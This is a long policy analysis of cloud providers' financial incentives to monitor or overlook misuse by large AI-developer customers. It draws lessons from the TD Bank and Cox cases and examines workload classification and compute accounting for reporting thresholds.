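A loss of $420 million would hurt any company and could endanger a small one. In a filing quoted on the web page *Primary documents*, CoreWeave warned investors that it expected a limited number of customers to provide a substantial part of its revenue for the foreseeable future. It named OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta as significant customers. In March 2025 OpenAI had agreed to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion by October 2030, or roughly $2 billion a year.

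For a provider like this, the cost of losing a customer includes the risk that it can't repay its lenders, which the simple model leaves out. Nvidia, its chip supplier, also has an interest in CoreWeave's survival because it owns close to 13 per cent of the company, according to Fortune. That stake gives Nvidia less reason to be strict with CoreWeave than with other cloud providers.

Microsoft as a whole looks far less dependent on any one customer. It states that no customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of its revenue in the year to June 2026. OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion, or 7 per cent of the total, including the share of its own revenue that it pays to Microsoft. But if all of that money went to the Intelligent Cloud division, it made up about 17 per cent of the division's revenue. Anyone judging a provider should ask what share of revenue each customer brings to the division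 that handles its account, since a figure for the whole company can conceal how much that division depends on one customer.

Under the model, three years of OpenAI's business would be worth about $30 billion to Microsoft at the division's average margin, ten times the invented loss from exposure. OpenAI probably pays less than other customers, but even at a 10 per cent margin its business would be worth $7.2 billion. Microsoft would therefore lose less by ignoring a violation than by closing the account, even if exposure were certain. These sums estimate a financial incentive and are not evidence that Microsoft has acted on it. They do suggest that fines of ordinary size have little influence on how a provider treats its largest customer.

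OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, about three months of its payments. A provider may find it harder to collect unpaid bills from a customer it has cut off.

### Owning part of the customer

When a provider owns shares in an AI developer, enforcement can reduce their value. Suppose a provider owns 25 per cent of the $400 million customer, the customer is worth $20 billion, and losing its cloud service would reduce that value by 30 per cent. The provider would lose another $1.5 billion, raising the cost of enforcement to $1.92 billion and the break-even to 64 per cent. Exposure would probably reduce the value of the shares too. If it did so by the same amount, the loss from exposure would rise to $4.5 billion and the break-even would fall to 43 per cent, still three times what it was without the shares.

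Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is the largest for which current accounts give details. Microsoft puts it at about 25 per cent and says it has provided $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it promised to invest. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, puts the stake at 27 per cent and values it at $135 billion. The percentages may differ because they are from different dates, since Microsoft's share shrank during the year as OpenAI restructured and raised money. On a call with investors in October 2025, Microsoft said it had "roughly 10Xed" its investment. At CentrumXP's valuation, a 10 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost Microsoft $13.5 billion, more than half of what it received from OpenAI as a customer that year.

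Amazon and Google both own non-voting shares in Anthropic. As of January 2025, the FTC counted reported investments of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. Anthropic had in turn committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. These figures are old for such a fast-moving business, so anyone assessing either company should use its latest filings instead.

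A provider invests in a developer, which uses much of the money to rent the provider's machines. The FTC's staff call this "circular spending". It gives the provider two reasons to keep the developer's account open, because closing it would end the rental income and damage the investment. One provider wrote in an internal document that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money. That could offset the lost rent, but not the loss on its shares if the developer collapsed.

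Some other terms the FTC describes also give providers more to lose from enforcement. Providers receive a share of the revenue developers earn from their models, and they build those models into their own products, so a provider that shut off its partner could lose that revenue and damage its own office software or voice assistant. Microsoft may have some protection against this. FTC staff quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to continue the work.

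A stake in a customer also makes it harder for a provider to claim ignorance. The FTC found that providers received confidential financial data from their partners and, in at least one partnership, advance notice of important decisions. Engineers from one company sometimes worked inside the other. Where the law punishes only providers that knew about a violation, an investor with this much access is easier to punish than a provider that only rents out computing power, as long as officials can obtain the documents.

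Companies may answer that the people who manage an investment are separate from those who manage the cloud account. At least one company in the FTC's study said publicly that different teams had negotiated the investment and the spending commitment. Yet internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two deals as linked, and one provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. A regulator should ask for the internal documents before accepting that the separation works.

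The FTC's staff wrote about competition and did not study how providers monitor customers, and they warned that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Two of the five commissioners objected to parts of it, according to *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). Ferguson became the agency's chairman within days, and *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, said it was uncertain how significant the report would be under the new administration. The contract terms are still good evidence of what providers stand to lose, regardless of the report's effect on policy.

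### The price of checking and the freedom to leave

Checking customers requires staff, but their pay is small compared with the profit from a large customer. If an investigation of the $400 million customer cost $500,000, that would be about a tenth of 1 per cent of the profit at stake. But a $5,000 ownership check would use up more than a year's profit from a customer who pays $10,000 a year at a 35 per cent margin. A provider might therefore check small customers only superficially because of the expense, and check large customers thoroughly but be reluctant to act on the results. Company accounts reveal little about what providers actually spend on checks. Microsoft reports revenue, cost of revenue and operating expenses for each division, with no separate line for customer checks.

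Questions can also drive customers away. If intrusive questions create a 5 per cent chance that a $400 million customer will leave, asking them has an expected cost of $20 million, even if the customer is honest. For a provider with 20 such customers, questioning them all has an expected cost of $400 million, as much as it would lose by closing one of the accounts.

How likely customers are to leave depends on their contracts and technology. The FTC warned that exclusivity clauses, spending commitments and technical barriers could make it hard for AI developers to change providers. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in the FTC's announcement that partnerships could "create lock-in". Lock-in is bad for competition, but it does let a provider ask a customer awkward questions without losing its business. CentrumXP reports that an April 2026 contract change allowed OpenAI to use Amazon's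 cloud, although OpenAI has also committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure.

The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. It gives customers a right to switch with no more than two months' notice and, as adopted, bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. In the model, easier switching has a mixed effect on the provider's cost of enforcement.

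Closing an account costs the provider less if customers move more often, because it can expect fewer years of business from each one. With two years remaining instead of three, the $400 million customer is worth $280 million, and the break-even falls from 14 to 9 per cent. The provider may also find a replacement sooner, because its rivals' customers can move as well.

Checking customers costs a provider more when an annoyed customer can move to a competitor that asks fewer questions. If the chance of leaving rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the expected cost of questioning each customer would rise from $21 million to $28 million, even with only two years of business at stake. Refusing service would also achieve less, because the customer can move its data to another cloud. An Israeli military unit reportedly did this after journalists exposed its use of Microsoft's cloud.

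The second problem largely disappears if every provider has to ask the same questions. Easier switching therefore works well with checks that are compulsory for all providers, but not with voluntary ones. Either way, the Data Act probably changes little for the largest AI developers. Its limits on switching charges do not appear to rule out penalties for ending a contract early, and a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips may find that no other provider has that many available.

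### Reasons to be too strict with a rival

A stake in one developer can make a provider harsh towards that developer's competitors. Suppose a provider owns 25 per cent of a developer worth $100 billion, and a rival developer pays it $400 million a year for computing power. If shutting out the rival raised the value of the provider's own developer by 2 per cent, the provider's stake would gain $500 million in value. That is more than the $420 million it would lose by closing the account, so the provider would profit from shutting out the rival even if the rival had done nothing wrong.

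The FTC suggested that a provider might consider limiting the computing power it sells to developers other than its partner, but did not report that any provider had done so. A provider can have this motive without a partner if it develops its own AI models, as all three cloud companies in the study do, according to the FTC's summary.

Monitoring duties would give such a provider a respectable excuse. In September 2023, the White House was considering making cloud providers report large purchases of computing power. Semafor pointed out that this could require Microsoft to report a promising start-up to the government if it rented machines from Azure to build a competitor to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

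Heim and colleagues acknowledge the worry about competition but expect their scheme's narrow scope to limit the effect. That offers AI developers little reassurance, because the few customers the scheme covers are the most likely to compete with the provider or its partner.

A provider can more easily single out a rival if it reports whatever looks suspicious to it than if it must report every customer above a fixed threshold. With that discretion, it can also report too much to protect itself, as banks have done. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, as Semafor notes. A sensible compromise is to use fixed thresholds for routine reports and to require written reasons, open to outside review, whenever a provider restricts a competitor on its own judgement.

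The bias may also show only in the provider's uneven application of a good rule. It might investigate a rival within days but give its partner months to explain the same facts. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with either case alone, so reviewers need to compare how the provider treats partners and rivals of similar size.

Microsoft's position has become more complicated since 2023 because it is now invested in Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* lists gains of $3.4 billion on OpenAI and $3.2 billion on Anthropic in the quarter to June 2026, though it puts the boost to net income at only $2 billion. Owning part of both competitors gives Microsoft less reason to favour one over the other, but it also gives Microsoft a reason to be lenient with both. That reason doesn't extend to a developer in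 which Microsoft has no shares.

### When enforcement pays

Many providers do close accounts, often out of self-interest. A customer who uses rented machines to attack other networks may also endanger the provider's own systems and its other customers. This damage occurs even if the public never hears of it, so its cost should not be multiplied by the small probability of public exposure. If a hacker who pays $1 million a year has even a 1 per cent chance of causing a $200 million breach at the provider, ignoring the abuse has an expected cost of $2 million, compared with $1.05 million for closing the account.

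Keeping other customers' trust gives a provider with a broad business a strong reason to enforce its rules. If a scandal cost Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division 2 per cent of its operating profit for three years, the loss would be about $3.4 billion, a little more than the hypothetical $3 billion. A provider with only a handful of customers has less to fear, especially if those customers care more about getting chips than about who else is renting them. The need for trust can also discourage monitoring. Semafor reported concerns that the White House's plan could amount to surveillance, and a company with valuable secrets may prefer a provider that doesn't look closely at any customer.

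Employees influence the result mainly by making exposure more likely. If several engineers know about the misuse and object to it, the chance that someone tells a journalist might be 20 per cent instead of 5. The expected cost of keeping the $400 million customer then rises to $600 million, so closing the account is cheaper. Resignations would also hurt the provider, because skilled AI staff are hard to replace, as companies told the FTC. Pressure from employees is strongest when the misuse is easy to understand and clearly wrong.

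All of these incentives are weak when a large developer trains a powerful model without telling the government. The developer pays its bills, its jobs do not threaten the provider's network or disturb other customers, and the few employees who could recognise the training run may not know whether it has been reported. A provider that enforces its rules against hackers every day could still have good financial reasons not to enforce them against this developer.

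## Check the incentives against the record of banks and internet providers

Banks and internet providers had to police their paying customers long before anyone asked cloud providers to. Prosecutions and lawsuits have exposed some of their internal documents, so we can compare what managers did with what the incentive model predicts. TD Bank and Cox Communications are the most useful cases. Both are well known because something went wrong, so they are good evidence of how a conflict of interest works but poor evidence of how often it leads to failure.

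### How banks report suspicious customers

The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to monitor their customers. In a large bank, software compares transactions with a set of rules called scenarios. One scenario might look for repeated cash deposits of just under $10,000, because banks must report cash transactions above that amount whether or not they look suspicious. A match produces an alert. An analyst reads the customer's history and either closes the alert with a written reason or opens a case for an investigator, who looks into the source of the money, the owners of any company involved and any linked accounts.

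If a bank has reason to suspect a crime involving $5,000 or more, it must send a suspicious activity report, usually within 30 days, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Police and prosecutors can search these reports. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank if the customer sues over it.

A bank that reports a customer doesn't have to close the account. This weakens the conflict of interest, because the bank can report a valuable customer and keep the revenue, at least until the authorities act. Lawmakers could create the same arrangement for cloud providers, with confidential reports and legal protection, and let the government decide whether to cut the customer off. Confidentiality would be harder to preserve, though, because an AI developer that trains its models with one provider could easily guess who had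 reported it.

The bank still has a lot of discretion before it files a report, and it can use it to save money. If it writes fewer scenarios, it gets fewer alerts and needs fewer analysts. Nobody outside the bank will notice a transaction that never triggered an alert.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, is the tenth-largest bank in the United States. On 10 October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to file inaccurate cash reports and to run an inadequate monitoring programme. According to the Department of Justice's case page, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank failed to update its programme for known risks between January 2014 and October 2023. Senior executives prioritised a convenient "customer experience" and what they called the "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets should not rise from year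 to year, even though the bank's profits and risks were growing.

*TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the department's announcement as reposted by the US tax authority, the IRS, reports that the bank did not monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Its software excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022. It also let more than $5 billion move through accounts it had already decided to close.

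Three criminal networks moved over $670 million through TD Bank. The largest network bribed employees and laundered more than $470 million in cash from sales of fentanyl and other drugs, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *TD Bank hit with $3B penalty in U.S. money laundering settlement* (2024). The bribes were gift cards worth about $57,000, or roughly $1 for every $8,200 laundered.

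The executives wanted to save money on staff and software. The case didn't depend on a customer being too valuable to lose, so it doesn't test the prediction that firms are lenient with their largest customers. It fits the model's other result that never checking is the cheapest policy when nobody punishes firms for failing to check.

Federal regulators and TD Bank's own internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring, but for years the bank faced few consequences. This suggests that a right to inspect cloud providers would not be enough. Inspectors also need a penalty that applies as soon as a firm ignores their first warning.

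The bank agreed to pay the Justice Department over $1.8 billion, and civil settlements with other agencies raised the total to about $3 billion. Spread over the period of the violations, that is roughly $300 million a year. If an executive in 2014 had estimated a one-in-three chance of such a penalty, its expected cost would have been about $100 million a year, and a large bank could easily have saved that much by keeping its budget flat.

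The authorities also capped the bank's assets and limited its ability to expand, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ’s First Money Laundering Plea* (2024). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set the cap at $434 billion for TD's two American banks. Unlike a fine, a cap costs the firm more the longer it takes to fix the problem. A regulator could similarly bar a cloud provider from signing new large AI customers until its checks work. Hospitals and other existing customers would keep their service.

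The plea agreement put the bank on probation for five years, until October 2029, and required an independent monitor for three. Toronto-Dominion changed its chief executive in February 2025, earlier than planned, and set out to shrink its American assets by about a tenth to make room for new business under the cap. It is too early to say whether the new monitoring is better, since the monitor's term runs until at least October 2027.

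A cloud provider could repeat TD Bank's failure by running a monitoring programme that looks adequate on paper but misses most customer activity. A regulator should ask what share of the chip-hours the provider sold went through its monitoring, and which products or regions it left out, because the number of alerts or closed accounts would not reveal these gaps.

The comparison has limits. TD Bank had millions of customers and needed software to sort through them, while a cloud provider may have only a few dozen customers large enough to train an advanced model, few enough for a handful of analysts to review by hand. A bank also sees the amount, payer and payee of every transfer, whereas a cloud provider has to infer what a customer's computing job does. Examiners routinely check how banks monitor their customers, but no American agency routinely checks how cloud providers monitor their customers'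 AI work.

### When fines produce too many reports

After a penalty like TD Bank's, other banks may decide to report anything that looks slightly odd. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) uses a formal model to show that excessive fines make banks report transactions that are less suspicious, which dilutes the information that investigators receive.

A simplified version shows why. A bank that wants to minimise its costs will report a transaction if:

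*probability that it is laundering × probability that officials later discover it × fine > cost of filing a report*

Suppose a report costs $100 to file and officials discover 10 per cent of the laundering that banks fail to report. If the fine is $10,000, a bank reports any transaction it thinks has more than a 10 per cent chance of being laundering, because at 10 per cent the expected fine equals the cost of filing (0.10 × 0.10 × $10,000 = $100). If the fine is $1 million, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 0.1 per cent chance.

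Now suppose the bank handles 10,000 transactions. It thinks 100 of them each have a 30 per cent chance of being laundering, 900 have a 2 per cent chance, and the other 9,000 have a 0.2 per cent chance. Investigators have time to look into 100 reports and can't tell the strong ones from the weak ones.

| Fine | Bank reports anything above | Reports filed | Laundering among them | Laundering found in 100 investigations |
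|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| $100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 48 | about 5 |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 66 | fewer than 1 |

At the highest fine, the bank reports every transaction, so no laundering goes unreported, but the reports contain no information about which transactions are suspicious. The bank also has no reason to pay analysts, since it would file the same reports without them.

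Takáts found the empirical evidence consistent with the model and suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $9,900 would raise the cost of filing to $10,000 and restore the 10 per cent cut-off even with the million-dollar fine. Another solution is to make banks rank their reports. The extra reports do harm in the example only because investigators choose among them at random. If investigators knew which 100 transactions worried the bank most, they would find 30 cases whatever the fine.

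Over-reporting has become a standard worry in this field, and Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) call it a crucial shortcoming that any anti-money-laundering system tries to fix. But Italian data suggest that supervision doesn't have to cause it. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential records from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to study on-site inspections. They compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

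This is consistent with Takáts, whose model is about excessive fines. A fine for missed laundering punishes only missing reports, but an inspector who reads a bank's files can also object to useless ones. The Italian result is therefore a reason to spend money on inspectors before raising fines.

Cloud providers would be less likely to flood the authorities with reports if the duty to report covered only the largest customers. If 50 developers a year trained models above a threshold, officials could read all 50 reports. A duty to report anything suspicious about any customer would bring the danger back. Charging cloud providers a fee for each report would be a bad idea, because it would give a firm that already fears losing a customer another reason not to report.

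### Cox and the customer who paid $317.63 a month

Internet providers have a weaker duty than banks. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives a provider a safe harbour, or protection from damages, for its customers' copyright infringement if it reasonably carries out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider that ignores this condition loses the protection but isn't automatically liable.

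Cox Communications sells internet access, telephone and cable television to 6 million American homes and businesses. In 2013 and 2014, the record companies' contractor, MarkMonitor, searched file-sharing networks for pirated music and sent Cox 163,148 notices about its subscribers. In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications* (2024), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how Cox handled them. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with an email warning and progressed to temporary suspension. It ignored the first complaint about each subscriber, limited the number of suspensions per day and eventually accepted no more than 600 notices a day from the record companies' association. If it cut off a subscriber and then reconnected them, it restarted its count of their strikes.

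Over those two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for breaking its acceptable-use policy and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. Non-payment is more common and easier to prove, so we should expect a gap. But Cox could disconnect subscribers on a large scale when its own money was at stake.

Internal messages showed staff considering the fees customers paid. One employee predicted that a customer would probably infringe again but wanted to give him another chance because "[H]e pays 317.63 a month." A manager responsible for piracy compliance told his team to "F the DMCA", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. An earlier lawsuit by the music company BMG had exposed the practice of reconnecting customers. In emails included in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *BMG Rights Management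 (US) LLC v. Cox Enterprises, Inc.* (2015), a manager called it an "unwritten semi-policy".

At $317.63 a month, the customer was worth about $3,800 a year. The incentive model predicts that a firm will close an account this small if it fears any serious consequences. Cox probably didn't fear them for a single subscriber, since no record company was likely to sue over one household. It also had many such customers. If it had lost 20,000 subscribers who each paid $100 a month because of a strict policy, its revenue would have fallen by $24 million a year. The model therefore has to include the cost of a whole policy as well as that of closing one account.

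In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $99,830.29 for each, or $1 billion in total.

#### Does a flat fee count as profit from infringement?

The jury had found Cox liable on two grounds, which the appeals court treated separately. Vicarious liability requires that a firm could supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. Contributory liability, as the appeals court understood it, requires that a firm knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

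The court rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged its subscribers a flat monthly fee and would have earned just as much if they had all stopped infringing. The judges cited an old comparison between a landlord, who collects a fixed rent whatever the tenant does, and the owner of a dance hall, who earns more when a band's unlicensed music brings in customers.

The record companies argued that piracy had attracted customers to Cox. File-sharing made up about 13 per cent of its traffic, and over 99 per cent of that file-sharing infringed copyright. They also showed that households that had received 20 or more infringement notices paid more per month than those with one or two. The court replied that people buy fast connections for many reasons, including lawful films and games, and that nobody had shown that customers chose Cox because it was lenient.

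The judges accepted that a provider loses money whenever it cancels a subscription. So Cox had a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, even though it didn't profit directly from infringement as the law defines it. A company lawyer who says that a court found "no financial interest" in customers' misuse may be right about the law but still not address the concern about incentives.

Cloud providers would have more trouble with this test because many of their customers pay by use. If a developer rents 10,000 chips for an extra 30 days to carry out a forbidden training run, at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the provider earns another $14.4 million from the run itself. The provider is then closer to the dance hall, while a customer who pays a fixed sum for reserved machines, used or not, is more like a tenant.

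The appeals court upheld the verdict on contributory liability because the jury had evidence that Cox kept serving particular customers it expected to infringe again. But the court cancelled the $1 billion award and ordered a new trial on damages.

#### The Supreme Court's decision

The new trial never took place. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe isn't enough, and neither is failing to cut them off.

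Cox met neither description. The Court took its warnings and account suspensions as discouraging infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses. Thomas added that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's acts, it usually says so expressly. The record companies objected that the DMCA's safe harbour would be pointless if providers weren't already liable. Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defences but imposes no liability of its own.

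Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but for a narrower reason. They would have kept providers liable for deliberately helping an infringer. They concluded that Cox hadn't done this, because the notices identified a connection and not the person using it, so Cox couldn't know who was infringing. They warned that the majority's rule made the safe harbour obsolete, because internet providers no longer faced "any realistic probability" of liability, whatever they knew about their customers.

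Tyler Ochoa, a law professor, thinks the majority missed an important difference between products and services. A company that sells a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer, while a service provider can end the relationship once it learns of misuse (Ochoa 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, confirms that the ruling is broad enough to protect services even when an ongoing relationship could allow the provider to monitor and control misuse. Cloud providers have that kind of relationship with their customers.

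The ruling concerns copyright, so it does not change cloud providers' duties under export controls and sanctions law. Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to try to benefit from it, though.

Congress offered internet providers a safe harbour from liability if they cut off repeat infringers, but the offer lost most of its value once the courts removed the threat of liability. A law that promised cloud providers immunity for careful checks would have the same weakness unless another law made careless providers liable. A direct duty to check, with a fine for failing to do so, doesn't depend on what courts decide about providers' liability for their customers.

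The two businesses also differ in who can detect misuse. MarkMonitor could watch file-sharing networks from outside, so the record companies could compare the number of notices they sent with Cox's 32 disconnections. Nobody outside a data centre can watch a training run in the same way, so if a lax cloud provider closed no accounts at all, there would be no ignored notices to use as evidence against it.

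In other respects, a cloud provider can justify strictness more easily. Cutting off a home connection punishes everyone in the household, and cutting off a university could punish thousands of people who did nothing wrong. A cloud provider that has done proper identity checks knows which company it is dealing with and can switch off only the machines involved. The checks also make it harder for the provider to claim, as Cox could, that it didn't know who was responsible.

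### The case that most firms comply

Cases like TD Bank's are rare, and financial firms report their customers in large numbers, but neither fact proves that they comply well. The Attorney General called TD Bank the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, but prosecutors can charge only the banks whose failures they discover. FinCEN counted about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, but TD Bank filed reports too.

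The Italian study is better evidence because it compares banks with and without inspections. It partly supports the defence, since banks responded to inspections by filing useful reports. But if a bank filed good reports only because it was inspected, it must have been missing or withholding them before. Some banks that inspectors have not yet visited are probably doing the same.

Internet providers also have a reasonable defence. Most of the large ones voluntarily joined the Copyright Alert System, an industry scheme for passing warnings to subscribers, though Cox refused. Cox produced data that it said showed each step of its own policy reduced later infringement. If most people stop after a warning, a small number of disconnections could be a sign of success. But that doesn't excuse Cox's decisions about customers whom its own staff expected to infringe again.

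Others in the industry shared Cox's concern about liability. The Common Sense Copyright Coalition (2025) and six trade associations filed a brief supporting Cox in the Supreme Court. One of them, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, represents web hosts and data centres, so firms close to the cloud business were also asking for protection from liability.

Internet providers' behaviour after the ruling will be better evidence of their motives than anything they said in court. If they keep disconnecting repeat infringers when they face little risk of liability, reputation or habit must have been part of the reason they complied. If they stop, the threat of damages was probably the main reason. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could investigate which happens, and the answer would help in deciding how far to rely on cloud providers' voluntary promises.

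## Establish what the provider can see

An investigator looking into misuse of a cloud service won't have a file of notices that the provider ignored, like the one against Cox, so the first step is to work out what the provider could have known.

A provider that failed to stop misuse may have been unable to see it, may have chosen not to look, or may have seen it and done nothing. A provider that could not see the misuse needs better tools or a narrower duty. One that chose not to look should face compulsory checks. One that saw it and did nothing should be penalized, or someone else should decide whether to act. If providers are liable only for misuse they knew about, they have a reason to claim in all three cases that they could not see it.

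Imagine that a customer rents 40,000 chips, says they are for weather forecasting and secretly trains an AI model that it should have reported. The provider says it had no way of telling. An investigator can test this with three sets of records:

- Invoices and system logs show what information the provider held. If nothing in them could distinguish forecasting from AI training, and no ordinary tool would have collected anything better, the provider is right.
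- Work schedules and compliance files show whether anyone compared those logs with the customer's stated purpose. If nobody did, the provider didn't look.
- Support tickets, emails and closed alerts show whether anyone noticed. If the provider's engineers had spent a week helping the customer speed up its AI training, somebody saw.

A provider can also be unable to see something because of its own earlier decision, such as switching off a log. The investigator should find out who made that decision, when, and whether it had a good reason, such as customers' demand for privacy.

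### What providers already hold

Heim and colleagues interviewed cloud providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they collect.

| Information | Does the provider already have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Yes | Often, because the customer supplies much of it |
| Billing records | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Chip counters | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
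| Power use | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Network traffic | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | No, by design | The provider can't normally check |

Identity records include names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers, and the location, device and language of each log-in. A mismatch among them is a reason to ask questions, but it proves little. Log-in times also wouldn't reveal that a Singapore company's engineers work in Beijing, because Singapore and China share a time zone. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest "enhanced due diligence", a banking practice that can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

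Billing records are more reliable, because the provider assigns the chips itself and charges for them by the second, hour or month.

Chips also contain counters that record activity such as the number of instructions carried out. To read these counters, a provider may need a tool from the chipmaker and privileged access to the rented machine, which it doesn't always have. It can measure power use without that access. A busy chip draws far more power than an idle one, although power doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work done.

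Network traffic shows which machines are exchanging data and are therefore probably working on the same job. External traffic also helps the provider tell whether a customer is training a model or serving one to the public, since a large training run has little contact with the internet, while a public model exchanges data with its users all day.

All of this is usage metadata, which the provider can collect without reading the customer's code or data. Providers promise not to read either. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) compares the commitments of the three largest. Amazon says it won't access customers' content without their consent and will disclose it only when the law requires. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no "backdoors", or hidden ways in, for governments. Microsoft also said it had not opened customer content when it investigated the Israeli military's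 use of its cloud. Google's terms are less explicit and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

These promises are valuable to customers, and an investigator shouldn't consider a provider negligent for keeping them. But they cover only the last row of the table, so they don't excuse a provider for accepting a very large order after seeing only a registration certificate.

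### Workload classification

To classify a workload, a provider compares its metadata with the patterns typical of different kinds of jobs. For AI, the useful categories are designing a model, training it, refining it with further training, and running it for users.

The crudest method uses only the customer's order. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast internal network, for months, probably wants to train a large model. A more precise method also uses the counters and the power and network records. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to keep their chips steadily busy and to produce regular patterns of communication between machines.

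They propose that a provider first list the few types of machine on which it could sell enough compute for such a run, and collect examples of known jobs on each. It then sets thresholds or trains software to recognise the categories. When a customer wants to use these machines, the provider checks who the customer is, asks what the job is and compares the answer with the metadata. If the two don't match, a person investigates.

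In one test they cite, software recognised which of ten AI model designs a job was using with 95 per cent accuracy. Other studies, some using only power records, were nearly as accurate on other kinds of job. But the studies date from 2017 to 2022, and the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on only a few types of machine, while real data centres are more varied.

Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year, of which 10 are training runs that customers should report, and its software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It will flag 9 or 10 of the reportable runs and about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so only about one flag in six will be correct. Sixty flags are few enough for staff to ask the customers about them, but they would be a poor basis for automatically reporting or cutting off anyone.

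Classification has other limits. The patterns it relies on change as training methods and chips change. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the results, which mixes running the model with training it. A determined customer may also disguise a job or split it among several providers. Metadata can show that a customer is training a large model, but not whether the model is dangerous.

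Providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of metadata and use it to understand customers' jobs and improve their service. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on how they analyse it. A provider that studies customers' jobs closely enough to make them run faster is hard to believe when it says it can't tell what kind of jobs they are.

### Compute accounting

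Compute accounting measures how much computing a customer has done, whatever the job was. The basic formula is:

*upper-bound operations = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieves. The result is an upper bound for any single job, because the customer may have divided the time among several jobs. If the provider can't measure utilisation, it has to assume a figure, and the bound then holds only if the customer's actual utilisation was no higher.

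President Biden's revoked order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. To find out how many H100 chips would reach it in 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, assume the peak speed used earlier for export controls, 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so each chip performs:

990 trillion × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 2.62 × 10²¹ operations

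Dividing 10²⁶ by this gives about 38,200 chips. Heim and colleagues give around 60,000 for the same period and utilisation. They don't state a chip speed, but their figure implies about 630 trillion operations per second, roughly 64 per cent of the speed assumed here. The H100 is also about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some developers use in training, and this further reduces the number of chips needed.

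| Assumed peak speed (operations per second) | H100s needed for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 630 trillion (implied by the figure of 60,000) | 60,000 |
| 990 trillion (16-bit numbers) | 38,200 |
| 1,980 trillion (8-bit numbers) | 19,100 |

A provider that would rather not report a customer can exploit this gap by choosing the assumptions. It could use the slower speed to calculate that a customer with 50,000 chips stayed below the threshold, even though at 990 trillion operations per second the same customer would have passed it after 69 days. A rule that relies on compute accounting should specify the speed, the length of the numbers and the utilisation to assume, or require the provider to measure them.

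A provider can also use the formula to rule customers out. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, which no real training run achieves, reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 13,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, or 6,500 with 8-bit numbers. Nearly all customers rent fewer than that, so the provider can leave them alone.

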